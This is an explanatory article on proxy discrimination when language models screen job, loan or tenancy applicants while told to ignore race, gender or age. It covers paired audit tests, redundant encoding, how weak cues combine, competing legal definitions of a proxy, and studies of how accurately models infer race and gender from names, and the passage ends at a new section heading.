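# Proxy use of race, gender and age by language models told to ignore them

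## What it means to tell a model to ignore race, gender or age

In automated decision-making, proxy use occurs when a person's race, gender, age or other protected attribute changes a decision through a detail that signals it, rather than through anything relevant to the task. Protected attributes are characteristics on which the law forbids employers, lenders and landlords to base certain decisions. A detail that signals one, such as a name, dialect or postcode, is a cue, and a cue that stands in for the attribute in a decision is a proxy. The problem arises with large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word, because people now use them to screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants. Many of these users tell the model to ignore race, gender and age, or delete those facts from the file.

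Both precautions draw on what computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, the view that a decision is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. The standard objection is that other inputs correlate with the attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, where a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

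### From a file to a yes, a score or a ranking

An employer in Chicago might use a language model to decide whom to interview. The file of one imaginary applicant, Lakisha Washington, lists a 1994 degree from Howard University and an address on the city's South Side. In the prompt (the model's instructions), the employer describes the job, asks for "Yes" or "No" and adds that race, gender and age must not influence the answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used very similar prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. The file doesn't state Washington's race, gender or age, but Howard is a historically Black university, the first name suggests a Black woman, and someone who graduated at 22 in 1994 is about 54 in 2026.

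The model treats prompt and file as one long string of text and computes a raw score, the logit, for every word that could come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the word. A yes/no decision therefore comes down to two numbers, and Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, take the difference between them as their measure of how favourable a response is:

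$$r = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

If $r$ is 0.2, "yes" has about a 55% chance against "no"; if $r$ is −0.2, about 45%. How that difference appears to the employer depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of word is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable word, so a drop in $r$ from 0.2 to −0.2 turns a certain interview into a certain rejection, while a drop from 4 to 3 (98% to 95%) doesn't change the answer. At temperature one the program draws words in proportion to their probabilities, and either drop lowers the rate of yeses over many runs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used temperature zero in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, while Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used temperature one in *Monocultural Biases* and ran every version of a file 20 times.

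A model produces scores and rankings as it does other text, by predicting the next word, which may be a digit or the label of a preferred candidate. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had models score résumés from 1 to 100, then looked at which ones reached the top score for each job. On such a shortlist, an applicant can miss an interview by a single point. Some employers also ask the model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. That text becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer.

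The developers of a conventional credit-scoring model choose the columns in its input table, so they can list them and delete any one. A language model takes in the whole file, including details nobody chose as criteria. Tan and colleagues list what often remains in a résumé after the name is removed: spoken languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. In Singapore, the setting of their experiment, listing "English, Malay, Jawi" under languages or volunteering at a mosque reveals a lot about ethnicity. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) remark in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that, with enough input features, one can expect the full set to predict any protected class. They had tables in mind, and free text has far more features.

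### Instruction and redaction

An anti-bias instruction is text in the prompt that tells the model not to discriminate, or to ignore a protected attribute. It adds a sentence containing the words "race", "gender" and "age" but removes nothing, so the model still processes Washington's name, college, graduation year and address. Whether the instruction has the intended effect depends on what the model learned in training, and one can only find out by testing.

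The wording of these instructions varies. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions: a short reminder of the law, a stern warning about legal consequences that forbids both favouring and disfavouring disadvantaged groups, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement of principle. Only the warning mentions age. The others include at most a general phrase about protected characteristics, so an employer who copied one of them would not have told the model how to treat a clue to age such as a 1994 degree.

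"Ignore" is ambiguous. Christian and Mazor tested three requests that a casual user might think equivalent: not to discriminate by race or gender, to ignore race and gender, and to estimate the decision the model would have made had it not known them. The third request succeeds if the model's answer matches its blinded baseline, which is the decision the same model gives when the attribute is absent from the input. Researchers can observe this baseline by running the model again with that information removed. They can't do the same with a human recruiter who has already read the name, and research on hindsight bias suggests that people are bad at reconstructing what they would have thought without a piece of knowledge.

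Redaction means deleting names, pronouns and other identifiers before the model sees the file. In Washington's case, a typical redactor would remove her name and probably her street address, but leave Howard and her graduation year, 1994. A stricter redactor could remove those too, but the employer may have good reason to want to know what an applicant studied and how long she has worked, and the dates of her past jobs would suggest roughly the same age as her graduation year.

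A redacted file gives a true blinded baseline only if nothing left in it signals the attribute. Christian and Mazor could come close because they built their 65 scenarios from templates that, apart from grammar, differed only in the stated race and gender. For the blinded version, they dropped both and wrote "they". A real résumé may still signal the attribute after redaction. More drastically, an engineer can edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, to neutralise the attribute there.

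### Three separate claims

Arguments about proxies often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the input contains information about the protected attribute, that the model can recover the attribute from the input, and that the recovered attribute changes the decision.

Whether the input carries information about an attribute depends on population statistics. Washington's postcode carries information about race if its residents differ in racial make-up from those of other postcodes, whether or not any model has learned this. Recoverability is how accurately one can predict the attribute from what remains in the input, and a particular reader may be much less accurate than the statistics allow. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found an example of this in people. Birth records showed Maurice and Jerome to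 be distinctively African-American names, but many people surveyed in Chicago did not perceive them that way, so the study did not use them. A model could similarly fail to infer race from a street that its training text hardly mentions. To find out what models do recover, Tan and colleagues asked them to classify applicants by gender and ethnicity, separately from the hiring decisions.

A model may be able to infer a person's race, gender or age without using it. Weerts and colleagues call the ability to infer such an attribute proxy capacity and the use of it proxy use, a distinction they take from Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). In their example, an algorithm could very likely predict skin colour from the photographs in a face recognition data set, but that does not mean every application built on those photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

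Datta and colleagues give a cleaner example with a bank and four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white ones, zip code has taken the place of race. Suppose instead that it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban. The bank could still infer every applicant's probable race from the address, but its lending rule has no association with race. The screener may behave like this second bank. Asked to guess Washington's race, it might answer correctly, and still return the same "Yes" under any name. Karvonen and Marks did find gaps close to zero when they used short prompts with an anti-bias instruction, although the names signalled race plainly. (The gaps did not stay at zero once the prompts became more realistic.)

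The third claim is also easy to overstate, because a decision can depend on a cue without depending on the attribute. If the screener marks Washington down for 1994, it may be reacting to her age, or the job may call for recent training. If it reacts to Howard, race is only one possible explanation. Karvonen and Marks, who used Howard as a cue for race, acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Proxy use is only the part of the effect that runs through the protected attribute and not through anything relevant to the job. Datta and colleagues require a proxy to be strongly associated with the attribute and to causally influence the output. They leave it to human judgement whether a given use is acceptable, since the law sometimes excuses proxy use on grounds of business necessity.

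Discrimination law uses two categories that do not match these claims exactly. In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. It roughly corresponds to direct discrimination in Europe, which, as Weerts and colleagues stress, does not require intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification, and it roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination in Europe. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without meaning to discriminate, according to a letter on hiring tests from the EEOC (2000), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on employment discrimination.

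### The paired test

A paired test can show that a decision depends on a cue by giving a model two files that differ only in that cue and comparing the decisions. The method comes from experiments on human employers, of which Bertrand and Mullainathan's is the best known. British researchers had been sending out matched fictitious applications since at least 1970. In the United States, investigators had more often sent pairs of trained actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two people are alike in everything but race and that the actors knew what the study was about, problems that written applications avoid.

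Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They picked first names that were far more common in one racial group than the other among babies born in Massachusetts from 1974 to 1979, and kept those that 30 members of the public could readily link to a race. They sent four résumés in reply to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair an African-American name. They then counted the employers' calls and e-mails.

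Of the 2,435 résumés with white names, 9.65% received a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. An applicant with a white name had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. Having a white name increased callbacks by as much as an estimated eight additional years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names. Employers who described themselves in the advertisement as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated African-American names no more favourably than other employers did.

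Bertrand and Mullainathan state most of their design's limits. They measured callbacks, not job offers. Some employers may not have noticed the name or recognised what it signalled. A name may suggest social class as well as race, although the researchers found little relationship between callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who gave it. They had considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation but decided against it because an affiliation conveys more than race. Howard on Washington's résumé may also convey more than race.

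A human employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the Boston and Chicago applications were not identical pairs. The researchers relied on random assignment across thousands of résumés, which measures an average gap but cannot show whether any one employer discriminated. A researcher can start afresh with a language model for each file and submit exactly the same text under each name. Christian and Mazor point out that this makes it possible to measure bias in a single case.

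Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models. In most pairs the two names received the same answer, so only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white name got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black name did in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a significant gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names.

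Comparing two names also doesn't show how either one scores relative to the blinded baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit that compared scores for named résumés with scores for the same résumé without a name. One model, Claude-fast, rated a well-qualified human resources résumé significantly higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. If the three increases had been equal, a test that only compared the names with one another would have shown no gap, even though the model was responding to the name.

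## Why leaving an attribute out does not remove it

Lakisha Washington's file meets the standard of fairness through unawareness before the employer deletes anything from it. A survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), states the standard for a language model as an equation:

$$\mathcal{M}(X;\theta)=\mathcal{M}(X_{\setminus A};\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for the numbers it learned in training, $X$ is the input, and $X_{\setminus A}$ is the same input without the protected attribute $A$. The model passes if both inputs give the same output. Washington's file never states her race, gender or age, so both sides of the equation contain the same text, and it holds regardless of how her name affects the output. The employer could count the name as part of $A$ and delete it, but the equation would still hold regardless of how the mention of Howard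 University affects the output.

Companies have publicly defended their decisions by saying that they left an attribute out. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute over the Apple Card, in which married couples noticed that each wife had a much lower credit limit than her husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. That may well have been true, but other inputs could still have produced the gap, either because they signalled gender or because they were relevant to credit risk.

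### Redundant encoding

The classic objection to unawareness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Suppose a man deletes the "sex" and "interested in" fields from his Facebook profile. The profile still shows his friends, and an earlier study had used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. The same information appears in many places, so removing it from one doesn't hide it, and a company barred from testing for membership of a group can use another test that is equivalent in practice. The best-known case is redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A redundant encoding can also have a discriminatory effect when nobody has noticed it.

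Their own proposal starts from similarity between people. Someone defines a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two applicants for the task at hand, and the difference between the decisions about them may not exceed it:

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y)$$

If two applicants are 0.05 apart, for example, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. A postcode with no bearing on the job would add nothing to the distance, so it could not justify different treatment. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is hard to find, and that comparing people from different groups may take human insight and knowledge of the field. Their alternative to blindness therefore requires someone to look at group membership.

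In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined the problem in employment law. They argued that a program trained on many variables will learn how relevant membership of a protected class is to the trait an employer wants, whether or not membership is among the inputs. This happens without anyone deliberately choosing a proxy, so efforts to eliminate prejudice cannot solve the problem alone.

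Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, quote that argument and go further. They hold that proxy discrimination by such programs is virtually inevitable when the forbidden trait helps to predict the outcome in a way that no permitted data capture more directly. Their clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease. People whose gene has more than a certain number of repeats will essentially always develop the disease, and no other variable improves the prediction. If the law keeps the genetic test from an insurer's model, the model will give weight to family history or, if that is also unavailable, to less obvious data such as spending habits or movements.

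Proxy use is no longer inevitable when the condition fails. Suppose that a job calls for tall people and that the model has data on neither height nor sex. It may give weight to applicants' Netflix viewing, because viewing predicts sex and sex predicts height. Once the employer adds height to the data, the model no longer has this reason to use viewing. Car insurance shows how new data can change whether the condition holds for a trait. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, and for a long time insurers had no good direct measure of careful driving. Devices that record sudden stops now increasingly provide one.

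### How weak cues add up

Most single cues are weak evidence of anyone's race, gender or age. Bayes' rule describes how they accumulate. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on proxies in lending, writes it in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid X)}{P(Z=0\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid Z=1)}{P(X\mid Z=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the odds that an applicant with cue $X$ belongs to the group. On the right, $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants. The fraction before it, the Bayes factor, is how many times more common the cue is inside the group than outside it.

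If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a group, the odds that an applicant is a member start at 1 to 4. A cue that appears in the files of 40% of members and 10% of everyone else has a Bayes factor of 4. It appears in the files of 800 members and 800 others, so an applicant with the cue has a 50% chance of being a member. If a second cue has the same frequencies and is independent of the first among both members and non-members, 320 members and 80 others have both cues, and the chance rises to 80%. With a third such cue, 128 members and 8 others have all three, and the chance is about 94%.

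Only 136 of the 10,000 applicants have all three cues. Another 6,264 have none, which is also informative, because 6.9% of them belong to the group, compared with 20% of the whole pool. If the group made up 3% of applicants instead of 20%, the same three cues would raise the probability of membership to only 66%. Sharma calculates that reaching 95% requires a Bayes factor of 19 when the group makes up half the pool, but about 614 when it makes up 3%.

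Cues in real files are rarely independent. An applicant's street, church and football club may all reflect the same neighbourhood. If the second and third cues accompany the first in every file, they add nothing, and the probability stays at 50%. If their Bayes factors are 2 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 4, it reaches 75%. So the arithmetic alone doesn't establish that a long enough file makes race almost certain. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, which examines the health records of over 7.7 million patients, says this idea is widely noted in theory but has little empirical evidence behind it.

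Cues can also reveal more together than separately. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year and both sexes afterwards. Suppose that 100 former pupils apply for a job, 40 from the boys-only years and 60 from later years, and that half of the later group are women. An applicant from this school is then 70% likely to be a man. If men and women are equally common in every year, the year of leaving school reveals nothing about sex on its own. But anyone who left this school in a boys-only year is certainly a man. Treating the two cues as independent and multiplying their Bayes factors would have given 70%.

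A simple proxy is a single feature that signals a protected attribute, like a postcode in a segregated city. Weerts and colleagues call a combination of features that together signal the attribute, such as school and year, a complex proxy. A reviewer who checks each line of a résumé for whether it reveals sex would pass both the school and the year, because neither reveals it alone.

Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the attribute from a cue or set of cues, and it depends on the population. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives the hypothetical example of a correlation that is absent in the world, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An employer who relies on national figures could therefore misjudge the correlation in their own area.

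Capacity can also vary within a single feature. Weerts and colleagues looked at 1994 US census data on 48,842 people, including each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are men. Of those listed as "own child", 55% are men, compared with 67% in the whole dataset. An average over the categories would understate how much "husband" reveals, so Sharma measures a feature's capacity by its most revealing value or range of values.

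### Where a cue gets its weight

Proxy capacity only makes proxy use possible. For a model that someone has fitted to past decisions, a standard result in statistics explains why the use follows. Let $Y$ be the score that past recruiters gave an applicant. Let $X$ be 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be 1 for members of a minority group and 0 for everyone else. Leaving out constants, which don't affect the weights, suppose the scores followed this rule:

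$$Y = bX + cZ$$

The postcode partly predicts the group, so $Z = dX + e$, where $e$ is the part of $Z$ that has no correlation with the postcode. Substituting this into the rule gives:

$$Y = bX + c(dX + e) = (b + cd)X + ce$$

Now the employer leaves out $Z$ and fits a regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict past scores. The regression cannot predict $ce$ from the postcode. It gives $X$ the weight $b + cd$, which is the postcode's own effect plus the part of the group's effect that the postcode predicts.

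Suppose recruiters took off one point for the postcode because of the commute ($b = -1$) and ten points for belonging to the group ($c = -10$). Group members make up 70% of applicants from the postcode and 10% of those from elsewhere, so $d = 0.6$. Without $Z$, the postcode's weight is $-1 + (-10 \times 0.6) = -7$. The scores, relative to an applicant who lost no points, change as follows:

| Applicant | Past recruiters | Model fitted without the group |
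|---|---|---|
| Group member in the postcode | −11 | −8 |
| Group member elsewhere | −10 | −1 |
| Other applicant in the postcode | −1 | −8 |
| Other applicant elsewhere | 0 | −1 |

Much of the penalty for belonging to the group now falls on everyone who lives in the postcode. Group members who live elsewhere gain nine points, while residents of the postcode who are outside the group lose seven. If half of all applicants live there, the average gap between the groups falls from 10.6 points to 4.4. With more cues, the model can predict $Z$ better, and the gap grows again. Weerts and colleagues observe that any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce an association between the outcome and a protected attribute.

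The economists Pope and Sydnor, whom Prince and Schwarcz quote, call this "classic omitted variable bias". In the formula, leaving the attribute out works if past recruiters did not penalise the group, so that $c$ is zero, or if the group is equally common inside and outside the postcode, so that $d$ is zero. In either case the postcode keeps its own weight of $b$.

The other cases have a known fix. The employer includes $Z$ when fitting the model, which recovers the true weight of −1 for the postcode, and then scores every new applicant using the same value of $Z$. Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables among their remedies. To build such a model, the employer needs to know which past applicants belonged to the group.

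Unlike this regression, a language model can be used without being fitted to past decisions. The arithmetic of cues still applies, since it depends on the file and not on who reads it. But Prince and Schwarcz have in mind a program trained on records with a known outcome, such as each customer's claims. That program finds substitutes for a missing trait because they improve its predictions of the outcome. When an employer deletes Washington's name, the language model's weights do not change, so it does not start learning substitutes in this way.

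Instead, the model brings associations from its training text, as modified by the developer's later training. Articles about a neighbourhood may focus on crime, and novels may give certain first names to servants. Such associations could serve as $c$ in the formula, but they don't depend on the employer's own record, so the screener can be biased or neutral regardless of how fairly the firm has hired in the past. Gao and colleagues found that the bias can also run in either direction. An employer can't look up a postcode's effect on the model's output in a list of weights, either. The case against unawareness therefore depends less on deduction and more on experiments for language models than for regressions.

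Some employers may bring back the regression problem by training the model further on their old hiring decisions, which again fits a model to past outcomes. Including a few of those decisions in the prompt as examples could have a similar effect.

### Four definitions of a proxy

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what makes a cue a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* compares the definitions in use and concludes that the term covers several related concerns. Four ideas recur, and whether a postcode or the length of an applicant's work history counts as a proxy depends on which one is applied.

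| A cue is a proxy if... | Postcode | Length of work history |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates with the attribute | Yes for ethnicity in a segregated city, no in an evenly mixed one | Yes for age, almost everywhere |
| its predictive value comes through the attribute | Yes if it predicts the outcome because of who lives there, no if because of the commute | Yes if it matters as a sign of age, no if it measures skill |
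| the attribute is one of its causes | Yes if ethnicity affected where people could live | Yes for age, though someone must still decide whether it is wrong to use |
| someone chose it in order to discriminate | Yes in redlining | Yes if an employer caps experience to keep out older applicants |

Defining a proxy by correlation gives the easiest test to check, but it includes too much. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", since so many features have some association with a protected attribute. Most of an ordinary résumé would count as a proxy for age under this definition.

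Prince and Schwarcz identify a proxy by asking why it is useful for prediction. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for BRCA variants. These variants are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims once the model took applicants' genes into account. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that took race into account.

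Weerts and colleagues illustrate the same idea with written language. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. A hiring program that rewards a wide vocabulary as a sign of qualifications will disadvantage religious applicants, but by Prince and Schwarcz's definition it is not using vocabulary as a proxy for religion.

Whether a cue counts as a proxy can depend on whether all of its predictive value must come through the attribute. Prince and Schwarcz require only that some of it does, whereas the US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma reports it, covers only cues that predict the outcome solely through their association with the group. In the recruiter example, the model takes off seven points for the postcode, six through its association with the group and one for the commute. The postcode is therefore a proxy under the first definition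 but not under the second. The second definition seems too lenient, since almost any cue has some small relevance of its own.

Sharma has a different objection, that a definition tied to an outcome makes the same feature a proxy for one task and not for another, and ignores the feature's overall relationship to the group. With a prompted language model, there may be no measured outcome, but the definition can still be adapted by asking whether the cue would affect the decision if it no longer signalled the attribute. For example, if an employer takes a short work history as a sign of comfort with new technology, the test is whether it would count for as much in an applicant of 55 who started work late.

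Under the causal definition from Kilbertus and colleagues, whose work Weerts and colleagues discuss, a proxy must be downstream of the protected attribute in a diagram of what causes what. Length of work history is clearly downstream of age, because older people have had more time to work. Postcode is harder to classify. If landlords turned away Black tenants, race affected where people live. But if children get both their ethnicity and their neighbourhood from their parents, the two only share a common cause, and postcode is not a proxy however well it predicts ethnicity. Being downstream is also not enough, because Kilbertus and colleagues count only those downstream variables that "we choose to label as a proxy". Some critics also reject the idea that race is a single variable that one could change while holding the rest of a person's life fixed.

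Intent is the oldest of the four criteria. According to Prince and Schwarcz, people historically understood proxy discrimination as deliberate, with redlining as the model case. This definition excludes an employer who doesn't know that a screening program is reacting to postcodes. Prince and Schwarcz assume that a program has no intentions of its own, and they count its discrimination as intentional only if someone builds in a discriminatory aim or knows that the program discriminates and keeps using it. By this standard, an employer who keeps using a program after an audit shows that it discriminates is doing so intentionally, while one who never tested it may not be.

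### The case for leaving it out anyway

Deleting the attribute does block the most direct form of discrimination, in which someone checks whether a person belongs to a group and treats members worse. In the recruiter example, deletion cut the average gap by more than half, even though the model still had a strong proxy for the attribute.

A model that could recover the attribute may not need it to make its predictions. Weerts and colleagues note that a conventional model is unlikely to rely on a proxy that doesn't help predict the outcome, and may not use one that does if other inputs are more informative. Unawareness should therefore work best when the file contains good direct evidence of the skills the job requires, which is a reason to ask applicants for work samples or test results as well as deleting their names.

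Many facts that correlate with a protected attribute are also relevant to the decision. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) grants that accurate decisions will often involve such facts. He adds that there is no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrying, or at which a fact is relevant enough to use anyway. In lending, Sharma notes that credit scores differ between demographic groups, but practitioners have agreed to accept them. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on permissible "proxy power" over time, as courts and developers learn more about particular variables.

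An employer who deleted everything that correlates with age would lose most of an applicant's career. Sharma describes a milder option for lending, where the length of a credit history helps to predict repayment but can also be a proxy for age. A lender could trim the value so that it no longer reveals age but still carries some information. An employer could do the same by recording any work history longer than ten years as "ten or more". Washington's entry for work history would then match that of a 35-year-old applicant, but their graduation years would still differ.

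The most serious argument for unawareness is that most stronger remedies require knowing who belongs to which group, and some would treat people differently because of it. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the resulting paradox that a decision-maker must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data before a program learns from them. Xiang (2021) looks to causal methods instead. US law generally treats discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute, so a technique that uses race to cancel its causal influence might be compatible with the law.

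The force of the paradox depends on where the attribute is used. Giving members of a group extra points when making a decision is plainly different treatment. The repaired regression uses group membership only to estimate the weights, then scores every applicant by the same rule. A paired test of a language model requires no information about any real applicant's race, because the researcher chooses the names. An employer can therefore make decisions without knowing applicants' race and still test whether race influences those decisions.

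### Whether a language model can be unaware

Anthis and colleagues go further, arguing that general-purpose language models cannot meet the standard of unawareness at all. These models learn from vast amounts of unstructured text full of protected attributes, and they readily infer such attributes from what people write. Removing these attributes would damage the text. For example, one sentence begins "Alice grew up in Portugal" and goes on to say that she therefore found a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Some attributes are built into the language itself, as with gendered nouns in Spanish and German. Since developers publish little about their training data, outsiders could not confirm that a model was unaware even if it were.

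This is a strong argument about training data, but an employer who deletes a name is trying to control what the model receives about one applicant. The distinction hardly mattered for a conventional lending model, because the same columns appeared in the training data and in each new application, and dropping "gender" removed it from both. A language model's training text is separate from the applicant's file. The survey's equation applies only to the file, and an employer can check it without knowing anything about the training data by running the model with and without a stated attribute.

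Anthis and colleagues also concede that people could use a language model for any conventional task, although they say this is not its main use or how companies advertise it. Returning "Yes" or "No" on a job application is such a task. Deletion also does less damage in this task, because a story about Alice's travels may need to mention Portugal, but an application for an accounting job usually does not.

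Unawareness can still serve as a rule about inputs, but it then loses much of its value. Removing gender from a lending model's training data at least prevents the model from learning a direct link between gender and repayment. A language model has already learned from text about men and women, Black and white people, and the colleges they attend, so it can still associate "Howard University" with Black applicants after an employer deletes the applicant's name. The rule is also harder to apply to some documents. An employer can decide which fields of an application form to keep, but the dialect in a cover letter may be a cue in every sentence, and no one can remove it without rewriting the letter.

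## How accurately models infer race, gender and age from indirect cues

The most direct way to test whether a model can infer a protected attribute is to give it a name, some posts or a conversation, ask for the person's race, gender or age, and compare its answers with the facts. This measures only whether the model can infer the attribute, because no interview or loan depends on the answer. Accuracy is highest for gender inferred from a full name, where it is almost perfect, and lowest for age inferred from the same name, where it is hardly better than guessing the same age for everyone.

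### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulators needed estimates of race long before language models existed. In the United States, lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not collect customers' race, which makes it hard to check whether they discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, therefore estimates race, as it explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. Its method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) traces to work by Elliott and colleagues in 2008 and 2009.

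BISG combines two tables from the US Census. The first gives the racial make-up of the people with each common surname. It lists 162,254 surnames and covers 90% of the population, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023). The second gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area. If $s$ is a person's surname and $g$ is the area where they live, the probability that they belong to group $r$ is:

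$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

The surname supplies a first estimate, $P(r\mid s)$. The method multiplies it by $P(g\mid r)$, the share of the group that lives in the area, then divides by the total over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for an invented surname and neighbourhood, with only two groups to keep it short:

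| Step | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Racial make-up of people with the surname | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the group's whole population that lives in the neighbourhood | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Product of the two | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| Product divided by the total (0.011%) | 73% | 27% |

The address raises the probability that this person is Black from 40% to 73%. If the same person moved to a neighbourhood where the two shares were reversed, the probability would fall to 14%.

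Multiplying in this way assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which can be false. For instance, the Census counts people of both Vietnamese and Chinese descent as Asian, but they tend to have different surnames and may live in different places.

### Race and gender from names

A language model needs no such tables, because its training text mentions many people by name alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Each state's sample had 10,000 people, divided equally among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompt gave a name and a county and asked for one of the four categories. The table shows the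 percentage of correct answers in Florida for the best model, a well-known older one and the weakest.

| Information given | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GLM-4.7-Flash | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8 | 78.5 | 62.3 | – |
| Full name | 82.8 | 78.2 | 70.7 | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0 | 69.9 | 58.0 | 68.2 |
| Surname | 69.7 | 64.7 | 59.0 | – |

Much of the models' advantage over BISG comes from first names, which standard BISG does not use. Given only the surname and county, Gemini and GPT-4o still beat BISG in both states, but the other four models did not. BISG was also limited to county-level location, and a county can hold more than a million people. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) notes that BISG does best when researchers match people to their census block.

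Dasanaike's abstract gives a larger gap, 84.7% for the best model against 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7% is Gemini's score on a subsample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. The full sample gives a better comparison, and its gap of nearly 16 points is still large. On the subsample, adding each voter's party registration raised Gemini's score to 86.7%, or six more correct answers. Adding age made almost no difference, and zip code was no more useful than county.

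The gap is widest for Black voters. In the Florida sample, BISG correctly identified 48.8% of them and Gemini 81.7%, though GPT-4.1-mini did no better than BISG. In North Carolina, Dasanaike found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and over 65% in the richest, because it treats people in mostly white areas as more likely to be white. The rise in Gemini's errors for Black voters with income was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but both methods did worse on Hispanic voters in richer areas. Living in a wealthy suburb is therefore less likely to hide a Black person's race from a good language model than from BISG.

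A model can score well overall and still recognise few members of a minority. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models the full names of 100,000 Florida voters, this time without equalising the groups. Always answering "white" would have been right for 63% of the voters. GPT-4o reached 84% overall but recognised only 55% of Black voters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 79% overall but recognised only 11% of Black voters. Many Black Americans have names that, unlike Lakisha Washington, are just as common among white people, so a model may be unable to infer their race from a name.

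Gender was much easier to infer, and all 12 models identified it correctly for 96% to 99% of voters, although accuracy for Asian voters was as low as 86%. Names that both sexes use are still difficult. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) reports that adding a birth year made most language models less accurate, even though it should help because some names have shifted from one sex to the other over time.

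How much a name reveals also depends on the country. Dasanaike asked the same six models to assign Lebanese voters to one of seven religious sects. Gemini correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap with those of other Christians.

### What people reveal in their writing

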